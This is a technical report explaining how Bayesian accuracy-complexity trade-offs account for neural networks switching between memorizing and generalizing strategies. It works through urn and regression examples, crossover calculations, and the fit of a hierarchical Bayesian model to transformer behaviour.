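# Bayesian accuracy-complexity trade-offs as explanations of strategy switching in neural networks

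## What switches between strategies need explaining?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these parameters in small steps to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network's predictions fit a set of examples. For part of training, the predictions may follow one rule almost exactly, then follow a different rule some thousands of steps later. Bayesian accuracy-complexity trade-offs are a family of explanations for such changes that treat the network as if it were choosing among candidate rules by weighing how well each fits the data against how complex it is. The family includes hierarchical Bayesian models, arguments from singular learning theory (a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions), and accounts based on the length of the shortest description of the data.

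In this report, a strategy, or solution, is a way of computing predictions that a network can implement, identified by its input-output behaviour. Two networks with different internal wiring follow the same strategy if they make the same predictions.

### Training on a finite mixture of tasks

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models, trained on artificial data for which the experimenter can calculate the best possible prediction. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of these experiments. The experimenter draws a fixed set of D tasks at random from a wide distribution of tasks, where D is called the task diversity. Each training sequence comes from one of these D tasks, picked at random. The network receives the sequence up to some point, called the context,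 and predicts what comes next. No label identifies the task, so the network has to infer it from the context to predict well. Using the context this way, without any change to the network's parameters, is called in-context learning.

Two strategies stand out in this setting, and both are optimal in the Bayesian sense for some assumption about where tasks come from. The memorizing predictor assumes that the current task is one of the D training tasks. It computes how probable each of them is given the context and averages their predictions:

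M(next | context) = Σ P(task d | context) × P(next | task d), summed over d = 1, …, D.

The generalizing predictor assumes that the task comes from the wider distribution. Its formula has the same form, but with an integral over all possible tasks instead of a sum over D tasks. Turnbull and Simon (2026) point out in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that memorizing and generalizing solutions both exist whenever a model learns from a finite sample of a larger population. For example, the memorizing solution in image generation is roughly to find the nearest training image.

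The memorizing predictor stores the training tasks rather than individual sequences, which are usually new each time. No predictor has a lower average loss on sequences from the training tasks, because the memorizing predictor's assumption about those sequences is true.

### An example with two urns

Suppose each task is an urn of red and blue balls, and the network predicts the colour of the next ball, drawn with replacement. There are two training urns (D = 2), one with 90% red balls and the other with 10%. The wider distribution gives every proportion of red the same probability.

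Suppose the context is two reds. The first urn produces two reds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the second with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The first urn therefore has a posterior probability of 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, and the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1, which is 0.89. The generalizing predictor ignores the two training urns and applies a pseudo-count rule:

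probability of a colour = (count of that colour + 1) / (draws + number of colours).

For red this gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75. The rule works as though the context held one extra ball of each colour. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives it for any number of colours, in a model where the urns are topics and the balls are words.

A context from a new urn might contain 9 reds in 30 draws. The memorizing predictor allows for only two urns. These draws are 9^12 times more likely under the 10% urn than under the 90% urn, so it predicts red with a probability of about 0.10. The generalizing predictor gives 10/32, or about 0.31, which is close to the observed frequency of 0.30.

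| Context | Memorizing predictor: probability of red | Generalizing predictor: probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| No draws yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One red | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Two reds | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 9 reds in 30 draws | 0.10 | 0.31 |

On the training urns, the memorizing predictor is more accurate, and its error falls faster as the number of draws grows. According to Cagnetta and Christensen, it needs roughly log D draws to identify one of D known urns, and the remaining error then shrinks exponentially. The error from estimating an unknown urn shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of draws. To implement the memorizing predictor, the network has to encode every training task in its parameters, as Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) describe in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*; the pseudo-count rule does not require encoding any of them.

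Much of the literature uses linear regression instead of urns. Each task is a hidden list of weights w, and the context consists of pairs (x, y) in which y is the weighted sum of the inputs x plus noise of variance σ². The memorizing predictor averages the D stored weight lists, counting each in proportion to exp(−squared error on the context / (2σ²)). The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which fits new weights to the context while pulling them towards zero.

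### The observations

The first switch to attract wide attention was from memorizing to generalizing. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to complete tables of arithmetic operations. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there matched the training level only after nearly a million. This delayed switch from memorized examples to a rule that also works on unseen ones is called grokking. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions.

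Three groups reported results on mixtures of tasks in 2023. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression problems with eight weights and varied D, the number of training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the trained network behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With very many tasks, it matched ridge regression. To find where the behavior changed, they increased the number of sequences per task while holding D constant. Below a certain D, the extra data moved the network towards the memorizing predictor. Above it, the extra data moved the network towards ridge regression, even though the memorizing predictor would have had a lower training loss. This task diversity threshold lay between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768) for their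 base model and between 2^11 and 2^12 for a smaller one. It did not change when they trained the smaller model four times as long. Whether the threshold is permanent is still disputed, because Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks in the urn setting move slowly towards memorizing even at high D.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, followed the same regression problem throughout training. For values of D between 2^7 and 2^11, the loss on new tasks fell until the network agreed with ridge regression and then rose again, which they called forgetting. By the end of training, the network was somewhere between the two predictors.

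Singh, Chan and colleagues introduced the name transience in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). They gave their network eight labelled images of handwritten characters and had it label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the right label from the context. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its parameters. To tell the two strategies apart, they tested the network on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only the context helps, and on sequences with no matching character in the context, where only stored labels help. The network learned to use the context but later lost that ability, as it slowly came to rely on stored labels and the training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped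 after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. They described the effect as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking.

Later studies found transience in several other settings. Gibson and colleagues found it in networks trained on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. It occurred at intermediate D, while networks trained on few chains memorized and those trained on very many kept generalizing. Cagnetta and Christensen saw it in a one-layer transformer trained on 512 urns with 32 colours each. Turnbull and Simon found the same order of events in kernel regression as the number of training examples grew. Kernel regression fits a weighted combination of fixed features, so it has no internal circuits to develop.

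A transient ability may not disappear entirely. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), removing memorized information from a transformer that had overfitted its regression tasks closed about half the gap between its performance on new tasks and its earlier best. The safest reading of "replacement" is therefore that a different strategy now governs the model's predictions.

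### Two puzzles

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, ask why a generalizing solution arises at all if it is less accurate on the training distribution than the memorizing one, and why it later fades.

A lack of room to store D tasks may partly answer the first question when D is very high. But it cannot explain transience, where the same network goes on to memorize those tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues also object that even where capacity does run out, countless inferior solutions would remain, and it is not clear why the network should learn the one that matches the true source of the tasks.

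Panwar and colleagues suggested a bias towards simple solutions. This would explain why ridge regression comes first, but not why the network later switches to the memorizing predictor. The memorizing predictor's lower loss explains that switch but leaves unexplained why ridge regression appears at all. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose that simplicity and loss both matter throughout training, and that the balance between them shifts over time.

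Networks trained on mixtures of tasks learn the general rule before they memorize the training tasks. In grokking on arithmetic tables, the order is reversed: networks memorize the examples first and learn the rule late, even though the rule seems simpler. The principle that simple solutions come first can't explain both cases on its own. A trade-off account also needs a definition of complexity and a description of how the weight of the evidence changes during training.

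### Bayes' rule, code lengths and complexity

The accounts of this kind share a small set of tools, the first of which is Bayes' rule. Write S for the training data, M for the memorizing strategy and G for the generalizing one. Then

log [P(M | S) / P(G | S)] = log [P(S | M) / P(S | G)] + log [P(M) / P(G)].

The left side is the log posterior odds, which is positive when the data and the prior together make M more probable than G. The first term on the right, the evidence, compares the probability of the data under the two strategies. The second term, the prior, is the preference between the strategies before any data.

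In the urn example, the memorizing predictor gives the first red in a sequence of two reds probability 0.5 and the second 0.82, so the pair has probability 0.41. The generalizing predictor gives the pair 0.5 × 0.67, or one third. The ratio is 1.23, and its logarithm to base 2 is about 0.3. If the prior favours the generalizing predictor by 1,024 to 1, the prior term is −10, so the log posterior odds after this one sequence are about −9.7. Each predictor uses Bayes' rule within a sequence to infer the urn, and the log posterior odds come from applying the rule again to the predictors themselves.

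The one third is a marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over everything that a hypothesis leaves open. The generalizing predictor leaves open the proportion of red, θ. Two reds have probability θ², and the average of θ² over all values of θ from 0 to 1 is one third. In a neural network, a strategy leaves the parameters open, since a great many settings implement the same strategy. Wurgaft and colleagues start their derivation from an integral over all settings that implement a given predictor. These settings make identical predictions, so the probability of the data comes out of the integral as a common factor. The share of prior probability on those settings remains, and it acts as the strategy's prior.

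Probabilities also translate into code lengths. In a prefix code, each possible message becomes a string of zeros and ones, and no codeword forms the beginning of another. Such a code can have only a limited number of short codewords, because a codeword of length ℓ takes up a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the available space and the fractions cannot add up to more than 1. The average codeword is shortest when a message of probability p gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits, apart from rounding, so a message of probability 1/8 gets 3 bits. Conversely, any set of code lengths ℓ defines probabilities of 2^(−ℓ).

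A predictor that gives high probability to what actually happens is a good compressor. Writing down the colours of the 30 draws from the new urn one by one takes 30 bits. A code built on the generalizing predictor takes 28.7 bits, and one built on the memorizing predictor takes 34.1, which is worse than using no predictor. If the best-fitting proportion, 30%, were known in advance, a code could use only 26.4 bits. The generalizing predictor needs 2.3 bits more because it leaves the proportion open, so a marginal likelihood already includes a penalty for flexibility. The usual training loss for predicting the next symbol is also an average code length, so loss and evidence measure the same quantity in different units. The same is true of squared error in regression with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, up to a scale factor and a constant.

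The prior still needs a value. One proposal is to set it by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(Q) of an object Q is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a universal computer, a machine able to run any program. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. A strategy is an object of this kind, because a program can implement it. The pseudo-count rule takes a line or two of code, while the memorizing predictor needs code plus a table of the D urns. If the prior probability of a strategy is proportional to 2^(−K), each extra bit of program halves it, and the log posterior odds to base 2 become a difference between two total lengths:

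[K(G) + bits for S using G] − [K(M) + bits for S using M].

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every object. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, a contradiction. Researchers therefore use upper bounds. Wurgaft and colleagues, who include a complexity-based prior in a model fitted to transformer predictions, compress each predictor's code and stored data with several standard programs and keep the smallest result. This bound depends on how the code is written and may not reflect how hard the strategy is for a transformer to implement, a weakness they acknowledge.

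None of this means that a network calculates a posterior. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each parameter according to the local slope of the loss. It never lists strategies or compares their probabilities. "The network selects the generalizing predictor" is shorthand for saying that, at that stage of training, the network's outputs are closer to those of the generalizing predictor than to those of the alternatives. Wurgaft and colleagues state that their approach is top-down and does not explain how training carries out the trade-off. Cagnetta and Christensen call the hierarchical Bayesian approach phenomenological because it fits the mixture of the two strategies to observed behaviour. They would like to derive from the data alone which strategy should dominate and how many examples that takes.

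## Why should the more complex solution win once there is enough data?

The versions of the accuracy-complexity trade-off differ on how to measure complexity and on how fast a network accumulates evidence, but they share one argument. Let g be the loss gap, which is the average loss of the simpler strategy minus that of the more complex one on the training distribution. Let E(n) be the amount of evidence after n training examples, and let C(n) be the complexity penalty, the total handicap on the more complex strategy. The log posterior odds of the complex strategy over the simple one are then

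log odds = E(n) × g − C(n).

In the simplest case, the examples are independent and E(n) = n. Under either strategy, their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities, so the logarithms add and each new example contributes an average advantage of g. Single examples may favour either strategy, but the sum of these fluctuations typically grows only as the square root of n, so the expected total advantage, gn, eventually outgrows it.

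Dividing E(n) × g − C(n) by E(n) leaves g − C(n)/E(n). If the penalty C(n) grows more slowly than the evidence E(n), the fraction shrinks towards zero. If the gap g is also positive, the odds must eventually favour the complex strategy, however large the penalty was at the start. The crossover point n* is the value of n at which E(n) × g equals C(n).

The condition on growth rates rules out some very complex strategies. *Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) discusses an extreme case, the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which predicts exactly the data set that occurred, so no hypothesis fits better. But for n draws of red and blue balls there are 2^n such hypotheses, one for each sequence of colours. If they share their prior probability equally, each has a penalty of at least n bits, the number needed to write down the colours. The penalty grows with every draw, so Sure Thing can't overtake a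 strategy that keeps compressing the data. By contrast, the memorizing predictor's description stops growing once it contains all D tasks.

### Three ways to calculate the crossover

The simplest calculation uses a fixed penalty. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, present it as a set of straight lines. Each line shows the expected description length of the data under one strategy as n grows. It starts at the number of bits needed to describe the strategy and rises by a constant number of bits per example. A complex strategy starts higher and rises more slowly, so its line crosses that of the simple strategy at

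n* = penalty / gap.

Suppose the complex strategy takes 500 more bits to describe. One bit is about 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), so the penalty is about 347 nats. With a gap of 0.01 nats per example, n* is about 34,700. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

In accounts based on singular learning theory, the penalty grows with the logarithm of n. The log odds are n × g − Δλ × log n, where Δλ is the difference between the two strategies' complexity coefficients. Carroll and colleagues give the crossover condition as log(n)/n = g/Δλ. With a gap of 0.01 and a coefficient difference of 50, n has to equal 5,000 × log n. Repeated substitution solves this quickly: starting from n = 50,000, the right-hand side is about 54,100, and putting that value back in gives 54,500, after which the result hardly moves. The penalty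 at that point is 545 nats. (The equation also has a solution just above n = 1, but the formula is an approximation for large n and means nothing there.)

Wurgaft and colleagues keep the penalty fixed and slow down the evidence instead, because a network learns less from its examples than an ideal Bayesian learner would. Their evidence grows as γn^(1−α), where γ and α are constants that they fit to the network's behaviour. The crossover is then

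n* = [penalty / (γ × gap)]^(1/(1−α)).

With γ = 1 and α = 1/2, the evidence grows as the square root of n. For a penalty of 347 nats and a gap of 0.01, the square root of n* must be about 34,700, so n* is about 1.2 billion. Doubling the penalty now quadruples the crossover point.

| Form | Crossover point (examples) | With twice the penalty | With a tenth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 347 nats | 34,700 | 69,300 | 347,000 |
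| Penalty of 50 × log n nats | 54,500 | 116,700 | 671,000 |
| Fixed penalty of 347 nats, evidence growing as √n | 1.2 billion | 4.8 billion | 120 billion |

In this example, the growth of the evidence matters far more than the form of the penalty. Carroll and colleagues trained each network on about 154 million sequences over 150,000 steps. Such a run would pass either of the two smaller crossover points within its first 60 steps, but it would have to be about eight times as long to reach 1.2 billion examples. If the evidence grew only as log n, a log n penalty would grow at the same rate, and the preference might never reverse, however much data there was.

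The posterior changes quickly around the crossover. With the fixed penalty and linear evidence, the odds go from 148 to 1 against the complex strategy to 148 to 1 in its favour within 1,000 examples, about 3% of n*. With square-root evidence the same change takes about 69 million examples, or 6% of n*.

### The Occam factor and the Bayesian information criterion

Part of the penalty follows from probability theory, without any stated preference for simplicity. A model has to divide a total probability of 1 among all the data sets it allows. MacKay explains that a model with more free parameters can predict a greater variety of data sets, so it gives less probability to those that a simpler model also predicts. If one of those data sets occurs, the simpler model has the higher marginal likelihood, which MacKay calls the evidence.

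For a model with one free parameter, he uses the approximation

evidence ≈ probability of the data at the best fit × (posterior width / prior width).

The fraction is the Occam factor. The prior width is the range of parameter values the model allowed before the data arrived, and the posterior width is the range that remains plausible afterwards. A model that needs a finely tuned parameter has a small posterior width and therefore a large penalty.

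The urn with 9 reds in 30 draws lets us check the approximation. Before any draws, the proportion of red could be anything from 0 to 1. After 30 draws, the posterior peaks around 0.30 with an effective width of about 0.21. The Occam factor is therefore about 0.21, which adds about 2.25 bits to the code length. The exact increase is 2.3 bits, which is how much longer the code based on the pseudo-count rule was than a code given the best-fitting proportion in advance.

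The posterior width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many draws halve it and add one bit to the penalty. In nats, each parameter costs ½ log n plus a constant. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, turned this into a rule for choosing among models with different numbers of parameters k: take the one with the largest value of

log(maximum likelihood) − ½ k log n.

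Statisticians call this the Bayesian information criterion. Schwarz proved that, for independent observations and a standard class of distributions, the remaining terms stay bounded as n grows. These terms include the prior probability of each model, so the leading terms don't depend on it. Under this criterion, the coefficient difference of 50 in the earlier example would correspond to 100 extra parameters.

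A neural network does not meet the assumptions behind the classical formula, because many of its parameter settings give the same predictions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extends the description-length argument to such models, replacing k/2 with a learning coefficient λ.

MacKay distinguishes the Occam factor from a prior bias against complex models. His example of such a bias comes from research on ancient stone circles, in which the prior for each theory of their geometry depended on the length of a computer program that decodes the data. The complexity prior of Wurgaft and colleagues is also a bias of this kind, and it imposes a fixed penalty. The Occam factor shrinks as data accumulate, so its penalty keeps growing, and MacKay points out that with enough data it becomes more important than the prior. If evidence grows in proportion to n,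 a steady loss gap eventually outweighs both penalties.

The urn example also shows a complete crossover. Here the simple strategy always gives red a probability of 0.5, and the complex strategy is the pseudo-count rule, which learns the proportion of red from the draws. The table gives the number of bits each strategy needs to encode the colours when exactly 30% or 50% of the draws are red.

| Draws | Always 0.5 | Pseudo-count rule, 30% red | Pseudo-count rule, 50% red |
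|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| 30 | 30 | 28.7 | 32.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 91.3 | 103.0 |

At 30% red, the more complex rule falls behind at first and takes the lead between 10 and 20 draws, but at 50% red it never catches up.

### Why the posterior can switch late

A marginal likelihood covers all of a model's predictions, including the early ones that a complex model makes while its parameters are still uncertain. Those early predictions can keep a complex model's marginal likelihood lower long after it has begun to predict better, as van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) showed in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* with the text of Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. They compared a model that predicts each character from the one before it with a model that uses the previous two characters and has many more probabilities to estimate.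 The one-character model predicted better for roughly the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The two-character model predicted better from then on, but its total code length did not become the shorter of the two until about 310,000 characters. Between those two points, a Bayesian average of the two models behaved like the one-character model, even though that model was now the less accurate.

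Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon. They address it with a prior over sequences of models instead of single models, so that the best model can change as the data accumulate. With that prior, the combined predictions begin to resemble those of the two-character model almost as soon as that model becomes more accurate.

The posterior odds can therefore start to favor the complex strategy well after it starts to predict better. On mixtures of tasks, however, the memorizing predictor has a complete table of tasks by definition, so it is more accurate on average from the first training sequence, and the whole delay comes from the complexity penalty. The assumed prior heavily affects when the switch happens, more than it affects which strategy eventually wins.

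### Three regimes of task diversity

Both the gap and the penalty depend on the task diversity D. Carroll and colleagues expect that as D increases, the loss gap between ridge regression and the memorizing predictor shrinks and the memorizing predictor becomes more complex. These two trends determine whether a simple phase appears and how long it lasts.

With very few tasks, the memorizing predictor can be both simpler and more accurate. If D = 1, it multiplies each input by a single stored list of weights and ignores the context, whereas ridge regression fits new weights to every context. The penalty is then negative, so the odds favour memorizing at every n, and training should lead straight to it.

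At intermediate D, the memorizing predictor is still more accurate than ridge regression but has become more complex. The odds favour ridge regression up to n* and the memorizing predictor afterwards, which is the pattern of transience.

At high D, the gap is small and the penalty large, so n* can exceed the length of any practical run. Suppose a rise in D multiplies the penalty by 10 and divides the gap by 1,000. In the fixed-penalty example, n* rises from 34,700 to about 347 million, more than twice the number of sequences in a run by Carroll and colleagues. With square-root evidence, it reaches about 10^17. A run that ends before the crossover looks the same as one in which no crossover would ever occur. The theory predicts that the more complex solution always replaces ridge regression eventually, but Carroll and colleagues' networks above the task diversity threshold kept using ridge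 regression, and they leave open why.

### When there is no crossover

If the two strategies have equal loss on the training distribution, the term with g disappears and only the penalty distinguishes them, so more data will never favour the complex strategy. Explaining a switch from a complex strategy to a simpler one with the same loss requires something else, such as the lower-order terms that the leading formula omits.

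If the gap in loss is small but not zero, the crossover still happens, only later. For every finite D, the memorizing predictor has a slightly lower loss than ridge regression, but their predictions converge as D grows. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the time to transience can approach infinity in this limit, so the generalizing predictor would persist however long training lasted.

The gap is exactly zero when the simple model contains the truth, as with the urn that is half red. The complex model contains the same truth, so its extra freedom only lets it fit chance variation slightly better. According to the MIT course notes *The Bayes Information Criterion (BIC)* (2015), this gain stays bounded in probability while the penalty grows as log n, so the probability of choosing the simple model approaches 1. If the truth lies outside the simple model, the gain grows in proportion to n and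 overtakes the penalty.

The notes contrast this with Hirotugu Akaike's older criterion, which subtracts a fixed 1 nat per parameter. For the half-red urn, that criterion would select the more complex model about 16% of the time, regardless of the number of draws. On task mixtures, the simple strategy is exactly right only if every training sequence comes from a new task, so that D is unlimited.

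The candidates may all be wrong, and the MIT notes warn that it is then unclear which criterion is best. The crossover argument still holds, because it compares the candidates with each other. *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* (Balasubramanian, 1996) derives the same leading terms without assuming that the true distribution belongs to either model. It also derives the smaller terms, which can matter when data are scarce. One of them depends on how many distinguishable distributions a model contains, so two models with the same number of parameters can have different penalties.

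With enough data, the odds favour the closest available approximation to the truth, and a network's size and architecture determine which approximations are available. A network too small to store D tasks might implement only a poor version of the memorizing predictor, with a higher loss than ridge regression. The loss gap would then be negative, and more data would shift the odds further towards the simple strategy.

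### Why "complex" does not mean "memorizing"

The loss gap applies only to the training distribution, so the argument doesn't show how well the winner predicts on other data. On mixtures of tasks, the complex strategy is the memorizing predictor, and switching to it worsens predictions on new tasks. But the pseudo-count rule, which is more complex than always giving red a probability of 0.5, adapts to urns of any composition.

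Marty and colleagues describe both outcomes for a network that classifies photographs of birds as water birds or land birds. The simplest strategy uses the background, because most water birds in the training set appear near water. A more complex strategy uses the bird's own features, and switching to it improves the classification of water birds standing on land. An even more complex strategy also infers which environment the photograph came from and uses patterns typical of that environment. This strategy has the lowest loss on the training mixture but can fail in an environment outside it.

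The strategy based on the bird's features therefore has the shortest total description only within a certain range of n. Suppose the background strategy takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess loss of 0.20 bits per photograph, the bird strategy takes 600 bits and has an excess loss of 0.05, and the environment strategy takes 3,600 bits and has no excess loss. The background strategy then has the shortest total description up to about 3,300 photographs, the bird strategy from there to 60,000, and the environment strategy beyond that. In such a case, increasing the training set past 60,000 photographs would make the classifier less reliable in new places.

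The range can also be empty, so that the bird strategy is never the best choice at any amount of data. If the environment strategy took only 700 bits to describe, it would overtake the background strategy at 3,000 photographs, before the bird strategy could. The preferred strategy would then change directly from one that fails when the background changes to one that can fail in a new environment.

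## How does the hierarchical Bayesian model predict what a transformer does?

The crossover argument gives the order in which strategies should dominate. Predicting a network's output after, say, 20,000 steps on 64 tasks also requires the sizes of the evidence and the penalty at that point, and a rule for turning the odds into a prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues supply both in a model they presented at NeurIPS in 2025. Their formula takes the training time and the task diversity D and returns a probability for each possible next symbol. It uses the loss and estimated complexity of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, but no information about the network's parameters. They set three constants by fitting the formula to the network's behaviour.

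### Two levels of inference

The approach comes from rational analysis, a method that the psychologist John R. Anderson introduced in cognitive science. It explains behaviour as the best possible adaptation to an environment, given a learner's goal and computational limits. For a network, the environment is the training distribution, the goal is a low loss, and the limits are the biases of the architecture and the training method.

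This view bears on a dispute about whether in-context learning is Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues called networks that matched ridge regression non-Bayesian, because the Bayes-optimal predictor for their training data is the memorizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues answer that ridge regression can also be optimal for a learner that starts with a strong preference for simple predictors and has not yet seen enough data to overcome it. But almost any behaviour can be made optimal by choosing the right prior, so this answer is convincing only if a few constants account for many observations.

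The model is hierarchical because it applies Bayes' rule both within a context and to the two predictors themselves. The output is an average of their predictions:

prediction = w × M(next | context) + (1 − w) × G(next | context),

where w is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor. It follows from the log posterior odds η through the sigmoid function, w = 1/(1 + e^(−η)). After two reds in the earlier urn example, the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.89 and the generalizing predictor 0.75. If η = −1, then w is 0.27 and the model predicts red with a probability of 0.79.

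### From training steps to log odds

The evidence term rests on a regularity of training: the loss tends to fall as a power of the number of steps. After n steps it is roughly

L(n) = L(∞) + A/n^α,

where L(∞) is the loss that training approaches, and A and α are constants. Wurgaft and colleagues add up the excess A/n^α over N steps, which comes to about A × N^(1−α)/(1−α) when α lies between 0 and 1. They divide this total by the average loss of a predictor on the training data, and treat the result as the number of updates that an ideal Bayesian learner would have needed. This effective number of samples is

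N_eff = γ × N^(1−α),

with all remaining factors collected in γ. If α = 0.5 and γ = 1, then 100,000 steps count as 316 and 10 million steps as 3,162. A hundred times as much training brings only ten times as much evidence.

The hierarchical Bayesian model gives each predictor a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is the predictor's estimated Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The exponent β allows for the difference between the length of a program and how hard it is for a transformer to implement. The value of β has a large effect, as a comparison between a memorizing predictor of 12,000 bits and a generalizing predictor of 4,000 bits shows. With β = 1, the memorizing predictor's penalty relative to the generalizing one is 8,000 bits, which no realistic amount of slowly growing evidence would overcome. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 46 bits, or odds of about 10^14 to 1. With β =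 0.2, it is 1.3 bits, and the prior favours the generalizing predictor by only 2.4 to 1.

Putting the two terms together gives

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL(D) − log 2 × [K_M(D)^β − K_G^β],

where ΔL(D) is the loss gap at task diversity D, and the factor log 2 converts bits to nats.

The definition of γ has the predictor's average loss in the denominator, so the two predictors should have different values of γ. But if each kept its own value, multiplying N_eff by that predictor's average loss would cancel the loss. Both predictors would then have the same evidence, and the loss gap would drop out of the log odds. Wurgaft and colleagues use a single γ for both predictors and for every D. This assumption is sensible because there is only one network and it learns at one rate, but it does not follow from the derivation.

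The prior is also less well grounded in algorithmic information theory than its form suggests. There are roughly 2^K objects of complexity K, each with weight 2^(−K^β), so when β is below 1 their combined weight is about 2^(K − K^β), which grows without limit as K increases. The weights can be normalized into probabilities here because the model considers only two predictors. Setting β = 1 would preserve the connection to algorithmic information theory, but the model would no longer fit.

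### The experiments and the measured inputs

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers, with 64 hidden dimensions and one attention head per layer, in three settings. The urn tasks had 8, 12 or 16 colours and contexts of 128 to 320 draws. The regression tasks had 8, 12 or 16 weights and contexts of 16 to 64 pairs.

The third setting was classification. Each of the D tasks is an item, a random list of 8 or 16 numbers, with a label of 0 or 1. The network receives a series of noisy items with their labels, followed by a new noisy version of one of them, and predicts its label. The memorizing predictor compares this last item with all D stored items and ignores the context. The generalizing predictor compares it with the items in the context and copies the labels of those that match best.

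The researchers varied the context length, the size of the tasks and the width of the networks' feedforward layers. For each combination of these settings, they trained 11 networks, one for each power of two from D = 4 to D = 4,096, usually for 100,000 steps. Larger mixtures contained all the tasks of the smaller ones. The outputs of the 11 networks at successive points in training form a map, with training time along one axis and D along the other. In total, they produced 72 maps from 792 training runs.

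The colour of each point on a map shows the relative distance between the network's output h and the two predictors:

relative distance = ½ × [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)].

Here d measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The result is 0 if the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 if it matches the memorizing predictor. The maps split into two regions, one for each predictor, with a fairly narrow boundary between them.

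The formula also needs the loss gap and the two complexities. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the losses directly from the predictors. Most of the loss comes from a few positions early in the context, which makes a simple average unstable, so they used the median of several averages.

The estimate of K for each predictor comes from compressing its code and data with lzma, bzip2, brotli and zstd. Before compression, comments and unnecessary spaces were removed from the Python code, and the stored numbers were replaced with successive differences. The memorizing predictor for 4,096 urns of 8 colours stores a table of 32,768 numbers. Random numbers hardly compress, so K_M should grow roughly in proportion to D, while K_G stays almost constant.

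They left out the software libraries that both predictors call, reasoning that these would add the same large constant to each. But because K has an exponent, a shared constant affects the penalty. In the example above with β = 0.5, adding a million bits to both predictors would cut the penalty from 46 bits to 4. A new fit could partly compensate with a larger β, so the fitted β depends on which code is counted as part of a predictor. In three of the classification conditions they also multiplied the estimate for the generalizing predictor by five.

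### How good is the fit, and what can it establish?

For each map, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's constants α, β and γ to the network's outputs on 80% of the combinations of training time and D, then tested its predictions on the other 20%. The table gives the mean results over all maps.

| Setting | Formula's predictions against the transformer's | Posterior w against relative distance |
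|---|---|---|
| Urns | rank correlation 0.97 | correlation 0.99 |
| Linear regression | R² 0.97 | correlation 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement 0.92 | correlation 0.98 |

The first column uses a different measure for each setting, so its rows are not comparable. A rank correlation, for instance, can show that the formula puts the probabilities in the right order, but not that the values are accurate.

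The second column adds little separate evidence, although Wurgaft and colleagues stress that they did not fit the formula to the relative distances. With squared error as the distance, which they used for regression, algebra shows that the relative distance equals the weight w that would make a mixture of the two predictors match the network best. The formula's w comes from fitting a mixture to the same outputs. The high correlation therefore shows that one formula in N and D can reproduce the best weight at each point of the map, but it does not independently confirm that the network mixes two predictors.

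Reproducing the weights with only three free constants is still an achievement. An earlier method fitted a separate weight at every point, which takes more than 900 parameters for many of the maps and gives no prediction for a new combination of N and D. But we need to rule out the possibility that any smooth formula with three free constants might fit as well. A map with two regions can be described mostly by the boundary's position, slope and width, which three constants can largely determine.

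Two features of the design count against that alternative. First, the loss gap and the complexities are measured, so the fit cannot adjust them separately for each D. Second, when Wurgaft and colleagues removed each constant in turn, the fit got worse. Without β, the model penalized complexity far too severely, and without α, it predicted that the networks would memorize much sooner than they did.

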